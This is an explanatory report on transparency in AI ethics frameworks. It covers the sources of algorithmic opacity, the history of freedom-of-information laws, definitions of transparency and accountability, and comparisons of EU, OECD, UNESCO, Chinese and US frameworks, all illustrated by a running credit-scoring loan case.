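# Transparency in AI Ethics Frameworks: Explainability, Documentation and Responsibility

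## What does it mean for an AI system to be transparent?

In the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), a system is transparent to a given audience when relevant, understandable information about it is available to them and sufficient for their purpose. Governments, companies and professional bodies have published many ethics frameworks, which are documents that state principles for building and using AI. Larsson and Heintz (2020) observe in *Transparency in artificial intelligence* that transparency is the most common principle in these frameworks. The word covers several demands, and an organisation can meet one well while neglecting the others. Depending on the framework, it may be expected to explain individual decisions, keep written records of a system's data, design and testing, give outsiders access to information, or tell people when they are dealing with a machine.

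Suppose a software company, the vendor, builds a credit-scoring model from the records of several hundred thousand past borrowers and sells it to a bank. A self-employed decorator applies to the bank for €15,000 to buy a van. The loan officer enters her application, and the model returns a score of 540. The bank lends only to people who score 600 or more, so the officer refuses the loan, but he cannot tell her why she scored 540. The financial regulator that supervises the bank has never examined how the model works.

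### Why so many AI systems are opaque

A system is opaque when people cannot see or follow how it works. The standard account of why this happens is Jenna Burrell's 2016 work on machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program extracts its rules from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Burrell began with the person who receives a system's decision, who rarely has "any concrete sense of how or why" the system classified a case as it did (quoted in *On the opacity of deep neural networks*). Burrell traced this to secrecy, technical illiteracy and the way learning algorithms work at scale, according to *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018).

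In cases of secrecy, a company or state deliberately conceals how its system works to protect itself, and this leaves room for deception. *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* (Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, 2022) mentions two more innocent motives, protecting intellectual property and preventing people from gaming a system once they know its rules. The vendor in the loan case has both worries, since a rival could copy the model and an applicant who knew exactly what it rewarded could make her figures look better than they are. The paper adds the related problem that people may not know an algorithm is judging them.

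Technical illiteracy is a lack of skills, such as the ability to read code, which few people have. If the vendor published all of its code, the decorator wouldn't learn anything from it, and the loan officer probably wouldn't either.

The remaining source of opacity is a mismatch between the mathematics of a learned model, which may weigh many variables at once, and the way people reason. According to *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), even a system's creators, who have the source code, learned parameters and training data, can find it difficult or impossible to work out how these combine to form a decision.

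These sources of opacity overlap. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) stresses that opacity can depend on the user as well as the system. Someone competent to understand a model in principle may fail in practice because it has too many connections and weights for one person to go through. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the rule that a neural network (a model made of many simple connected units) ends up with from the process by which it learned that rule, and finds both hard to understand. It attributes much of the difficulty in understanding the learning process to properties also found in complex natural systems, such as sensitivity to starting conditions. If that is right, two training runs that began from slightly different values might give the decorator different scores,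 and the vendor might be unable to explain the difference.

*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) divides opacity differently. It distinguishes "shallow" opacity, which comes from power structures, from "standard" opacity, which comes from the method of processing, and adds a "deep" kind that concerns the information itself and how it holds up when new methods or additional data arrive. That scheme was designed for questions of privacy and suits them well. Burrell's is more useful for the loan case because it points to remedies, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adopts Burrell's idea that different forms of opacity need different remedies. A court order can end secrecy, for example, but it doesn't help a loan officer who cannot read code. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* expresses hope that systems able to explain themselves could reduce the opacity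 caused by both illiteracy and complexity, while secrecy may be hard to overcome and sometimes ought to stay. Some caution is needed about complexity, because *Liability regimes in the age of AI* warns that an explanation added to a black-box model may still fail to establish what caused the output.

### From Swedish archives to algorithms

The word "transparency" is a metaphor. Larsson and Heintz place it in the same family as "I see the point", "a clear argument" and "in the dark", which linguists describe as the conceptual metaphor *knowing is seeing*. "Black box" is a negative term from the same family. Because people value knowledge, transparency sounds good even before anyone has asked what it would achieve. But critics object that a person can see into a thing without understanding it.

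The practice of transparency is older than the political use of the word. On 2 December 1766 Sweden adopted a press law that the Library of Congress, in *250 Years of Press Freedom in Sweden* (2016), describes as the first to give a country's citizens access to public documents. Paragraph 10 of the law, *His Majesty's Gracious Ordinance Regarding the Freedom of Writing*, opened the archives to anyone who wanted to copy official papers, and officials who obstructed them risked dismissal. Paragraph 7 let anyone, whether or not they were party to a case, obtain a record listing each judge's vote beside their full name. Access to information therefore included, from the start, knowing who had made a decision.

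The freedom was limited. Church authorities still had to approve theological manuscripts, negotiations with foreign powers could stay secret, and a writer who insulted the Estates, the Swedish parliament, could be executed in grave cases. Even so, political argument flourished. According to the online archive Primary Sources on Copyright, about two political pamphlets appeared each week over five years. A more restrictive law replaced the ordinance in 1774.

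The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham supplied the theory of transparency. *Before transparency* credits him with bringing the concept into the language in 1789, but Bentham called most of what people now mean by transparency "publicity", as Heald (2022) notes in *The Uses and Abuses of Transparency*. Heald also recalls Bentham's panopticon, a prison design in which a guard could watch every inmate, as a reminder that transparency and surveillance are closely related. It matters a great deal who can see whom. In the loan case, the decorator can see almost nothing of the bank's model, even though the bank can see a good deal of her finances.

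Sweden's law remained an exception for a long time. The United States passed its freedom-of-information act in 1966 and made it effective with amendments in 1974, according to the Chydenius Foundation's *Anders Chydenius and the Origins of World's First Freedom of Information Act* (2006). Erkkilä (2020), in *Transparency in Public Administration*, dates the start of the worldwide spread to the 1970s and 1980s, with surges after the Cold War and in the early 2000s, by which time even autocracies were adopting such laws. But these laws do not cover private businesses, as Heald points out, so the decorator could not use a freedom-of-information request to get information from the bank or the vendor.

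"Transparency" became the usual political term only in the 1990s. Larsson and Heintz searched the Web of Science, a database of scientific articles, and found the word almost absent before 1970 but occurring close to 7,000 times a year by 2018. This count overstates interest in the political idea, because the word appears most often in physics, followed by materials science and optics, and in these fields it commonly means that light passes through a material. Erkkilä's evidence from Finland is narrower but more relevant. Finns had long discussed access to government papers as "publicity", meaning democratic control, or as "openness", meaning government by consensus. They began to use "transparency" as well in the late 1990s, with a new interest in efficiency and economic competitiveness. Writers on algorithms then adopted the term, and *The Black Box Society* (2015), by the legal scholar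 Frank Pasquale, popularized the "black box" as its opposite.

Computer scientists already used the word "transparent", and their sense of it can be the opposite of the ethical one. Hayes and colleagues note that in software engineering it may describe network processes that remain invisible. If a bank's software sends each loan application to a vendor's servers without the loan officer noticing, an engineer may call the connection transparent, while someone concerned with ethics could call it opaque because the officer can't see it.

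### Information about what, for whom and for what purpose

Hayes and colleagues offer a definition meant to work across disciplines, in which transparency always involves an object X, an audience A and a purpose P. X is transparent to A when relevant and understandable information about X is available and accessible to A, and sufficient for A to accomplish P. They call this *moral* transparency when P is to give an account of how X supports or conflicts with relevant values and goals, such as fairness or privacy.

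The conditions can fail separately. If the vendor never recorded where its borrower data came from, that information is unavailable. If the vendor has the record but refuses to share it, the information is available but not accessible. Information in a footnote that no search will find is hardly more accessible. People may also receive information that they cannot understand, or that is clear but does not answer their questions.

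Hayes and colleagues also insist that transparency is a state of affairs, whereas openness is an attitude. When Edward Snowden leaked documents about surveillance by the US National Security Agency, the agency became somewhat more transparent to the public, although it had not been open. An organisation can also be open without being transparent, as happens when it willingly releases so much unsorted material that nobody can use it.

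On this definition, the question "is the credit model transparent?" is incomplete without an audience and a purpose. The three parties who might ask it about the decorator's loan would specify these differently. The applicant's row follows an example from Hayes and colleagues.

| Audience (A) | Object (X) | Purpose (P) | What might suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The reasons for this refusal | To contest it | The factors that lowered her score, in plain words, and how to appeal |
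| Loan officer | The reliability of the score | To judge when to rely on it and when to question it | What the score measures and which applicants the model tends to misjudge |
| Regulator | The model's effects on all applicants, and the bank's procedures | To check that lending is lawful and fair | Training data, error and refusal rates by group, records of how staff use the score |

Suppose a bank writes to a self-employed decorator that her irregular income over the past two years lowered her credit score the most, and that she would have passed with steadier earnings. She can now dispute the figures if they are wrong. A regulator learns almost nothing from the same letter, because the reason could sound sensible in her case even if the model refuses self-employed women far more often than equally creditworthy men.

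Now suppose that the vendor instead releases a 200-page technical report with error rates for every group of borrowers. The regulator can use the report, but the decorator cannot find her own case in it, and the loan officer, who has ten minutes for each application, will not read it. He might need to know only that the vendor built the model mostly from the records of salaried employees, so he should trust scores for the self-employed less, but this may not appear until page 140.

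Not every audience has to see everything. Hayes and colleagues accept limits on access if an organisation documents and justifies them, and if an agency with sufficient powers can examine the confidential parts more thoroughly. The regulator could then read what the vendor keeps from its rivals. However, the definition has a weakness, because whoever chooses A and P largely determines whether a system counts as transparent. For example, the vendor could truthfully call its model transparent to its own engineers for the purpose of fixing bugs.

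It also matters what is being made transparent. "Algorithmic transparency" is a common phrase, but an algorithm is, strictly speaking, a finite series of steps for solving a class of problems, and many of the things people want to know about an AI system are not in the algorithm. One report on algorithmic transparency, cited by Larsson and Heintz, lists seven matters to address. Only one concerns algorithms; the others concern data, goals, outcomes, compliance, influence and usage. Larsson and Heintz argue that unfair results seldom come from code written to discriminate. Such results tend to arise from the interaction between the data and the learning process, so reading the code is very unlikely to reveal them.

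For this reason Larsson and Heintz prefer the wider term "transparency in AI", which covers the whole system and its setting, including trade secrets, public understanding of data and algorithms, and the markets through which personal data moves. In the loan case, algorithmic transparency would cover the calculation that produced the score of 540. Transparency in AI would also cover where the borrower records came from, why the bank set its cutoff at 600 and whether the loan officer may overrule the score. The wider scope seems right, but the label is less convincing. "AI" is hardly more precise than "algorithm", and Larsson and Heintz cite a count of at least 70 definitions of intelligence. Hayes and colleagues reach a similar position by asking for transparency *concerning* algorithms as well as transparency *of* them.

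### Responsibility, accountability, answerability and liability

Hayes and colleagues hold that moral transparency serves responsibility and accountability in general. Those two words, and two near neighbours, are easy to confuse.

A person or organisation is responsible for an act or outcome that can properly be attributed to them. Responsibility can concern the past, as when the bank has to account for refusing the decorator, or the future, as when the vendor has to ensure next year's model treats the self-employed properly.

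Accountability is narrower. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament, an auditor or, for the bank, the regulator. The consequences need only be possible, and can be as informal as bad publicity. (Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a general willingness to behave fairly and openly.) By the 2007 definition, transparency alone is not accountability, because information can be public without any particular forum examining it. If the bank published its refusal rates on its website but nobody had the standing to question them, it would be transparent about those rates without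 being accountable to anyone for them.

Answerability is the part of responsibility that requires an actor to give reasons to the people affected. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* places answerability at the first step of accountability, where the actor explains itself to a forum before any debate or sanction. The bank can owe the decorator reasons even though she cannot punish it.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or to bear a penalty, and an AI system's opacity can affect who wins a liability case. A person who seeks compensation may have to prove what caused the damage, and *Liability regimes in the age of AI* predicts that the opacity of complex systems will remain among the most critical obstacles to that proof. If the decorator lost contracts because she had no van, she might have to show that her score was wrong and that a fault in the model caused the error, while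 the vendor held most of the evidence.

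## What do ethics frameworks ask for when they ask for transparency?

The usual baseline for this question is a survey by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), who collected 84 documents containing principles or guidelines for ethical AI and sorted their contents under eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84, more than any other principle. Justice and fairness came next with 68, followed by non-maleficence (the avoidance of harm) and responsibility with 60 each.

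The figure of 73 overstates the agreement between frameworks. Jobin and colleagues grouped eight codes under transparency, including explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure, as well as explicability, which some frameworks treat as a separate principle. The 73 would include both a company that promised to communicate openly with its customers and a regulator that wanted experts to inspect source code.

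Jobin and colleagues found that the documents disagreed widely about transparency. Depending on the document, developers and users of AI should disclose that they use it, their source code, how they use data, the evidence for using AI, the system's limitations, who is responsible for it, its possible impact or how much they have invested. Some issuers wanted explanations in non-technical terms, which would suit the decorator whose loan the bank refused, while others wanted explanations that a human auditor could check, which would suit the regulator. Most presented transparency as a way to reduce harm and improve AI, though some gave legal reasons or hoped to build trust, and a few connected it with democracy and public participation.

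The proposed methods varied with the issuer. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while the private sector proposed most of the technical solutions. A company might prefer a software tool because, unlike an audit, it need not give outsiders access. Jobin and colleagues mention the suspicion that companies use ethics guidelines to turn social problems into technical ones, or to avoid regulation altogether.

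The survey also reflects the period in which it was done. Of the 84 documents, 88% had come out after 2016, and the United States and the United Kingdom together had produced more than a third. No African or South American country was represented except through international bodies. Several of the frameworks that matter most today were published after the survey or have changed since.

### Five frameworks side by side

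In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI. One is transparency, which consists of traceability, explainability and communication. The summary in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) extends the requirement to the business model behind a system as well as its data and workings.

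The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, followed a month later with the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It revised the text in May 2024, so the current wording differs from the version that most studies discuss. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its own recommendation in 2021.

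China's State Council issued a development plan for AI in July 2017, aiming to lead the world in the technology by 2030. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2022, instead sets out principles for protecting the public from harmful automated systems. Sebastião and Dias (2025) analyse both documents and quote their main passages in *AI Transparency*.

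| Framework | What people should be able to find out | Who should tell them |
|---|---|---|
| EU expert group (2019) | How the data, system and business model work; the reasons for a decision, in a form that suits the person concerned; that they are dealing with AI, and what it can and cannot do | Developers and deployers, for whom the group later wrote a checklist |
| OECD (2024 text) | What AI systems can and cannot do; that they are interacting with one, including at work; where "feasible and useful", the data, factors, processes or logic behind an output; enough to challenge an output that harms them | "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active role in a system's life cycle |
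| UNESCO (2021) | That an algorithm made or informed a decision; the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and freedoms; where human rights are under serious threat, possibly code or datasets | "AI actors" and public institutions |
| China's plan (2017) | No explicit requirement to inform users or explain decisions, according to Sebastião and Dias | The government, which is to set up a system of traceability and accountability |
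| US Blueprint (2022) | That a system is in use, how it works overall and what part automation plays; who is responsible for it; why it produced an outcome | Designers, developers and deployers |

Of the frameworks in the table, only the Blueprint would have the bank tell the decorator who is responsible for the model. UNESCO's text goes beyond information by letting her put her case to a designated member of staff who can review and correct the decision. It also asks for a meaningful explanation with any decision whose effect on the "end user" is lasting, hard to reverse or otherwise risky. In the loan case the end user is arguably the loan officer, so the decorator would do better to rely on the separate passage about reasons for decisions that affect a person's rights.

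The OECD's 2024 revision changed what information people should get to challenge an AI system's outcome. Under the 2019 wording, people adversely affected by a system should be able to challenge the outcome based on plain information about the factors and logic behind it. The revision moved this plain-language information to the clause about understanding an output. It also added sources of data to the information, but with the condition "where feasible and useful". People challenging an output should now get information that makes a challenge possible, but the OECD does not specify what that information is.

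The OECD lists this change among its clarifications, and its effect on the decorator is mixed. She could now ask where the vendor got its borrower records, but a bank that could not explain her score of 540 might reply that a plain account of the model's logic was not feasible. Under the older text, the bank would have had to argue that the account was inappropriate to the context or beyond the state of the art. The new text keeps both of those limits.

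The frameworks also classify traceability, the ability to reconstruct how an output came about and who did what, differently. The EU group treats it as part of transparency. The OECD moved it to the accountability principle in 2024, judging that it fits best there, and asks AI actors to keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable so that they can analyse outputs and respond to inquiries. UNESCO mentions it under both headings. If the bank kept perfect logs but showed them only to its auditor, it would partly meet the EU group's transparency requirement but make no progress towards the OECD's transparency principle.

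Four of the five frameworks are still current, but none of the four gives the decorator a right she could enforce in court. The EU group turned its guidelines into a self-assessment checklist in July 2020, after a trial with volunteers, and trainers still use the checklist. OECD's *Evolving with innovation* lists 47 jurisdictions, including the EU, that endorse the OECD principles. OECD recommendations are not legally binding, but they carry a political commitment, and adherents are expected to do their best to follow them. The UNESCO recommendation is also non-binding, but member states have to report regularly on how they carry it out. China Justice Observer's legal portal entry *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017) lists the Chinese plan as valid, and the plan's last goals run to 2030.

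The Blueprint is the exception. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a non-binding statement from the previous administration and dates the change of federal direction to January 2025, when President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI and called for a plan to remove barriers to AI development. *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI* reports that the Blueprint disappeared from the White House website immediately, but also that it had profoundly influenced state and local rules. Some of its demands may therefore survive in binding laws.

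Even a framework in daily use leaves many decisions to its users. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes a training course for engineers, ethics reviewers and policymakers built around the EU group's checklist. Prégent and Grinbaum point out that someone can recognise the importance of transparency and still not know what to disclose, to whom or under what conditions. In early sessions, participants struggled to match the problems they had found to the right requirement, understandably, since a single problem can fit several. Profiling employees' behaviour, for example, might raise privacy, fairness, transparency or human agency concerns, depending on the system and on who is judging it.

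### A study of how four documents frame transparency

Sebastião and Dias study communication at the University of Lisbon. They wanted to know how official documents frame AI transparency, what exactly the documents want people to see, what kind of accountability they create and whom they make responsible for providing information. In communication research, a frame is a point of view that a writer selects and that makes some features of a subject stand out. The pair searched three databases of academic literature in English, French and Portuguese, found no existing model of how texts frame AI transparency, and built one with five frames:

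- Understandability and explainability: people can follow how a system works and why it reached a decision.
- Accountability and governance: identifiable parties answer for a system's use and effects.
- User awareness and communication: people know when they are interacting with AI, what part it plays in a decision, and what it can and cannot do.
- Documentation and access to information: developers keep detailed records of a system's design and functioning, and those who need the records can get them.
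- Ethical and legal compliance: transparency helps to ensure that a system respects fairness, privacy, human rights and the law.

The compliance frame is the odd one out, because it gives a purpose for transparency and leaves open what anyone should disclose.

Sebastião and Dias applied the model to the Chinese plan in English translation, the 2019 version of the OECD recommendation, the US Blueprint and the EU's AI Act of 2024. They chose these documents for their scope, recency and relevance, and because the issuers shape the rules for much of the world's AI. Using MAXQDA, a program for analysing texts, they searched for "transparency", "accountability", "responsibility" and related forms such as "transparent". They chose these words because they assumed that transparency is tied to the attribution of responsibility. They marked each passage together with the sentences before and after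 it, assigned it to a frame, and agreed on the examples to publish.

The coders also sorted the documents by event or process transparency and by soft or hard accountability. *Event* transparency means disclosing particular data, results or impacts, such as the bank's refusal rates. *Process* transparency means showing the logic, steps and governance behind them, such as how a score of 540 leads to a refusal. The coders found a planned comparison of "clear" and "fuzzy" information too subjective and too close to the explainability frame, so it was dropped.

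The AI Act is the only document in which they find all five frames applied to transparency. The OECD text covers explainability, user awareness and a general form of accountability. The Blueprint touches on several frames but emphasizes explainability most, and the Chinese plan covers little beyond traceability and accountability. Across the documents, they find more attention to events than to processes, and more soft accountability than hard. Most importantly, in their reading, only the AI Act clearly assigns transparency obligations to specific actors, the providers and deployers of AI systems. They conclude that the other documents lack enforcement and propose an international framework with mandatory technical standards and a governing body.

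That central finding is worded too broadly. The Blueprint passage they quote begins with "Designers, developers, and deployers of automated systems", and their diagram lists those groups as the responsible entities. So the Blueprint does name who should be transparent, but it gives them all the same task. If the decorator asked for an explanation, the vendor and the bank could each refer her to the other. The AI Act, by contrast, divides the duties between provider and deployer and makes them law.

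The sample is also small, with only four documents of very uneven length. Without annexes they run to 467 pages, of which the AI Act accounts for 376 and the OECD document for eleven, so a keyword search had far more text to cover in the Act. The Act was the only statute in the sample, so the study can't show whether the Act assigns duties because it is European, because it is recent or because statutes usually do.

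Some of the coding is hard to follow. The Blueprint calls for clear descriptions of how a system works as a whole, which seems to fit the study's own definition of process transparency, but Sebastião and Dias code the passage as event transparency. They place a sentence about audits for discrimination under user awareness, although an audit does not tell people that they are dealing with a machine. One of their examples of legal compliance in the AI Act is a rule about written policies and procedures, which could equally illustrate documentation. The claim that the documents favour events over processes is therefore weakly supported. The five frames are still a useful checklist of what transparency can mean, as long as readers don't treat them as strictly separate.

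Sebastião and Dias contradict themselves about China's plan, writing in one place that it "emphasises the importance of transparency in AI development" and in another that it "does not explicitly mention transparency as a focus area". DigiChina's English *Full Translation* (2017) contains the word in a call for "the transparency of production processes", but that passage is about smart factories, not explaining AI. A keyword search of a translation also depends on the translator's choice of words.

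Whether the plan addresses transparency depends mainly on whether traceability counts as transparency. It does in the EU expert group's scheme, so the plan, which calls for a traceability system, addresses transparency under that scheme. The OECD's current scheme would put the same system under accountability. Under either scheme, a traceability system set up by the state might help a Chinese regulator investigate a lender without giving a rejected loan applicant any information.

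Sebastião and Dias make a plainer mistake about the OECD recommendation. They first call it one of two binding documents in their sample, and later call it non-binding. The later statement is correct, since the OECD says its recommendations are not legally binding. The AI Act is therefore the only binding text of the four, and differs more from the others than the earlier passage suggests.

Sebastião and Dias also use the term "soft accountability" inconsistently. In the table where they introduce it, adapted from Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford (2018), organisations under soft accountability must answer for their actions, while under hard accountability others can also punish them and demand compensation. In their results, soft accountability means voluntary mechanisms such as codes of conduct, and hard accountability means binding ones.

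The two definitions can classify the same case differently. Suppose a law required the bank to justify each refusal to an ombudsman who could neither fine it nor award damages. This would be soft accountability in the original sense, because the bank would have to answer but would face no sanction. By the later definition it would be hard, because the duty is legal. The study's coding is also inconsistent, since it classes a sentence from the AI Act about what providers "shall ensure" as soft, even though the Act is binding law. This report uses the original definition. Under that definition, it is doubtful that the OECD principles create even soft accountability, because they say that AI actors should be accountable but don't name a forum to which anyone must answer.

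### Definitions in standards and regulation

*Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, by Genovesi, Haimerl and other German researchers and practitioners, compares seven documents published between 2019 and 2024, using the same 24 questions for each. Only the AI Act is also covered by Sebastião and Dias. The other six include the EU expert group's guidelines, an OECD tool for classifying AI systems, and two international technical standards, ISO 22989 on terminology and IEEE 7000 on ethical design. The remaining two are German: VDE SPEC 90012, a specification for describing trustworthy systems, and a guideline from the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS.

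The group checked each document for specific points, such as whether it defines transparency, whether it calls on developers to disclose training data, error rates or business interests, and whether its named audiences include auditors or people who are affected by a system but never use it. At least two members rated each document "yes", "no" or "unclear" on every question. When they disagreed, at least five members decided together, and they chose "unclear" if they could not all agree.

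All seven documents discuss transparency, but three of them (the OECD tool, the VDE specification and the Fraunhofer guideline) define it unclearly or not at all. All except IEEE 7000, which was written for systems in general and not only AI, connect transparency with explaining particular outputs. Under most of them, people should also know when they are dealing with AI. Genovesi and colleagues conclude that no two of the documents have fully compatible conceptions of transparency. They attribute this partly to the drafters' tendency to list measures and let the concept emerge from the list, instead of defining it first and deriving the measures from it.

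A perfect match between two documents was unlikely with 24 questions and three possible ratings, so the specific differences are more informative than the lack of a match. Every document accepts that different audiences need different information, but the audiences are often vague. All seven include end users, and all but ISO 22989 include people like the decorator, who are affected without using the system. Only four clearly mention testing or auditing organisations, and only the AI Act and the VDE specification single out regulators and public authorities. An organisation that followed one of the other five could reasonably design its disclosures without considering what regulators need.

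Most of the documents are also written as if a single company makes the system. Only the AI Act explicitly covers the case where one firm builds a general-purpose model and another turns it into a product. The documents give even less attention to taking a system out of service. Only ISO 22989 raises transparency at this stage, such as about whether the organisation has deleted the data, and even there the group found no concrete measures.

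Genovesi and colleagues' method has two advantages over the frame analysis. Readers can check each question against the text, and the "unclear" rating records ambiguity where a frame would require choosing one reading. But the group drew its questions from the same seven documents it then rated, so the comparison cannot identify a demand that all seven omit. The selection of documents also came out of discussions about German standardisation, and the group calls the work a pilot study. It provides little evidence of how governments and companies elsewhere use the word "transparency".

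### Transparency as a model's own conduct

Companies wrote 19 of the 84 documents in the survey by Jobin and colleagues, slightly more than government agencies did. One company document, from IBM, has "Trust and Transparency" in its title. At the time of the survey, "transparency" usually referred to what an organisation should reveal or explain about its systems. AI developers now also use the word to describe how a model should behave.

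In its Model Spec, OpenAI describes how it wants its models to act and asks them to be honest and transparent with users. Transparency here is a standard for the model's own conduct. Pairing it with honesty brings it close to candour, which people ordinarily look for in a colleague or an adviser.

The EU expert group asks people and organisations to provide information about a system, whereas OpenAI asks the system itself to provide it in conversation. A company could do well on one and badly on the other, for example by training a model to be candid about its own uncertainty while keeping the training data secret, or by publishing thorough documentation of a model that misleads its users. The Model Spec also provides some transparency in the older sense, because anyone can read what behaviour OpenAI intends and compare it with what the models do.

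Suppose the bank put a chatbot built on such a model on its website, and the decorator asked it why she had scored 540. The chatbot might candidly answer that it doesn't know because it has no access to the scoring model. By the standard of honest conduct, that is a good reply, and certainly better than an invented reason. But it would give her none of the information about her refusal that the OECD, UNESCO or the Blueprint calls for.

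## Is transparency good in itself or only for what it makes possible?

Most defences of transparency point to its effects. Muralidharan and Savulescu list the benefits people usually claim for transparent algorithms: similar cases get similar treatment, AI becomes more trustworthy, and people can challenge decisions or plan to avoid bad ones. If transparency is valuable only for such effects, an organisation that could achieve them another way, such as through audits, would have no reason to be transparent. But if transparency is also good in itself, or part of something that is, the organisation might still owe people information that had no practical benefit for them.

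### Transparency as a "pro-ethical" condition

In *The ethics of information transparency*, Turilli and Floridi (2009) call transparency a "pro-ethical" condition rather than an ethical principle, because they think disclosure matters ethically only when it affects an ethical principle. Much disclosure has no such effect. When an operating system displays a notice of new e-mail, for example, nobody is treated better or worse as a result.

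Transparency can affect other principles in two ways. Accountability, safety, welfare and informed consent *depend* on information. When Ford recalled 13 million Firestone tyres that were prone to blow-outs, drivers could protect themselves only because they learned of the danger. Privacy, anonymity and copyright *regulate* information by limiting who may see or use it. Transparency supports them when an organisation publishes those limits, as a consent form does by stating who will see a patient's details. Disclosure can also damage any of these principles if it is false, inadequate or excessive. Turilli and Floridi therefore reject both full disclosure and total secrecy as general policies, and want organisations to judge what to disclose case by case.

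They also distinguish data from information. Data are differences that someone can perceive or record, such as magnetised spots on a disk or entries in a database. Information is what people or machines produce from data, and it must be meaningful and true. The vendor's table of past repayments is data, while "applicants with irregular income default more often" is information if it is true. The accounting firm Andersen's results on the energy company Enron were easy to understand but misrepresented Enron's finances, so they were not information by this definition.

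Turning data into information involves choices that can be careless or unfair. Turilli and Floridi therefore want an organisation to disclose how it produced its information as well as the information itself. Suppose the bank told the decorator that people who score 540 default twice as often as people who score 600. To judge that claim, she would need to know whose repayments the vendor had counted, over what period, and what it had counted as a default. If software does this work, the organisation should also disclose which ethical constraints the designers built into it. Turilli had earlier proposed a way to translate principles into conditions a program must meet before it carries out an operation. For example, a bank's program might retrieve an applicant's file only if she had consented.

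The demand to disclose methods is the most useful part of the paper, but the truth requirement fits poorly with the rest. If false statements are not information, releasing them cannot be information transparency, yet Turilli and Floridi say that false details are one way information transparency does harm. It would be more consistent to say that *disclosure* can help or harm, depending on its content.

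In 2018 Floridi and colleagues gave a related idea, *explicability*, the status of a principle. Their framework, *AI4People*, added it to four principles from medical ethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice). Explicability combines intelligibility, meaning that people can understand how a system works, with accountability, meaning that they can find out who is responsible for how it works. The vendor could meet the first demand by describing its model, but to meet the second, someone would have to tell the decorator who chose the training data and who set the cutoff at 600. Even as a principle, explicability serves mainly to support the other four, since people can hardly tell whether a system is beneficial or just without knowing how it works and who answers for it. Critics have called the principle misdirected, and its demand for accountability presupposes that someone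 is responsible.

Hayes (2020), in *An ethical intuitionist account of transparency of algorithms and its gradations*, replies to Turilli and Floridi. Hayes agrees that transparency is valuable as a means but argues that it can still be a value or a principle. Liberty is still a value even though people can use it to do terrible things. Hayes derives a duty to make things knowable from more basic duties, including beneficence, truthfulness and justice, and grounds it in knowledge, which Hayes considers good in itself. The duty is *prima facie*, meaning that weightier duties can override it but never remove it.

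This dispute is partly about words, because both sides value transparency for what it leads to. In practice, they differ over the burden of proof. Hayes presumes disclosure, so a bank that keeps its model secret has to justify the secrecy. Turilli and Floridi don't presume it, so the bank would only have to weigh the likely consequences.

### Respect for rational agents

The media ethicist Patrick Plaisance argued in 2007 that transparency is rooted in Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy. Kant held that people must treat one another as ends and never merely as means. As Hayes summarises Plaisance's argument, respect for a person's "rational agency and free will" rules out lying and so calls for openness and honesty. On this view, people who set their own goals need true beliefs to pursue them, and misleading them takes away part of that choice. Giving someone reasons is then a form of respect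 in itself, whatever they do with the reasons.

One difficulty is that people can avoid lying by saying nothing. If the bank tells the decorator only that it has refused her loan, it has not deceived her. Bowen (2025) makes a related objection from within Kantian ethics in *Why risky and amoral ‘transparency’ fails as a lone ethical concept*. Bowen argues that truthfulness is a moral principle, but transparency is a tool, like a stonecutter's saw that can shape a work of art or bring down an occupied building, and that the intention behind it is what matters morally. Bowen disputes Plaisance's claim that deception requires an absence of transparency, quoting a public relations practitioner who described releasing "so much information they will never find the thing we are worried about".

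That example weakens Plaisance's claim less than it seems to. If nobody can find the important fact, it is not accessible, so by the definition of Hayes and colleagues the organisation has not been transparent about it. This defence works partly by building the ethical requirements into the meaning of "transparency". Bowen's emphasis on intention is also more useful for judging the discloser than for assessing what the recipient gets. If the bank gave the decorator a clear and accurate explanation only because it feared a fine, it would deserve no moral credit, but she would still have everything she needed from the explanation.

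It is harder to show that a duty not to lie also requires disclosure. Hayes tries to do so by asking whether disclosing or withholding treats the person as an end. A defendant whom an algorithm rates as likely to reoffend may need to know what went into the rating, because otherwise he cannot challenge it and may receive an unfair prison sentence. Withholding the inputs would fail to respect him as an agent. This is persuasive, but it relies on what the defendant could do with the information, which brings the Kantian argument closer to the instrumental one.

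### A right to explanation

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) starts from what people can do with explanations. Vredenburgh uses a theory on which a right must protect an important and widespread interest against a real threat, do so better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject.

The interest in this case is *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers and to pursue them within an institution's rules. People use it when they comment on a proposed rule, plan how to qualify for something or contest a mistake. Vredenburgh thinks it matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid because the institutions can coerce them or distribute goods they need. Lending can qualify, since many people can't carry out their plans without credit. Such institutions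 are often opaque, and algorithms can make them more so.

Vredenburgh concludes that institutions must explain their rules, the reasons for them, and what generally causes the outcomes that the rules reward. The decorator would learn which rule led to her refusal, why the bank uses it, and what tends to make self-employed borrowers repay, but the bank would not have to reconstruct how it calculated her score of 540.

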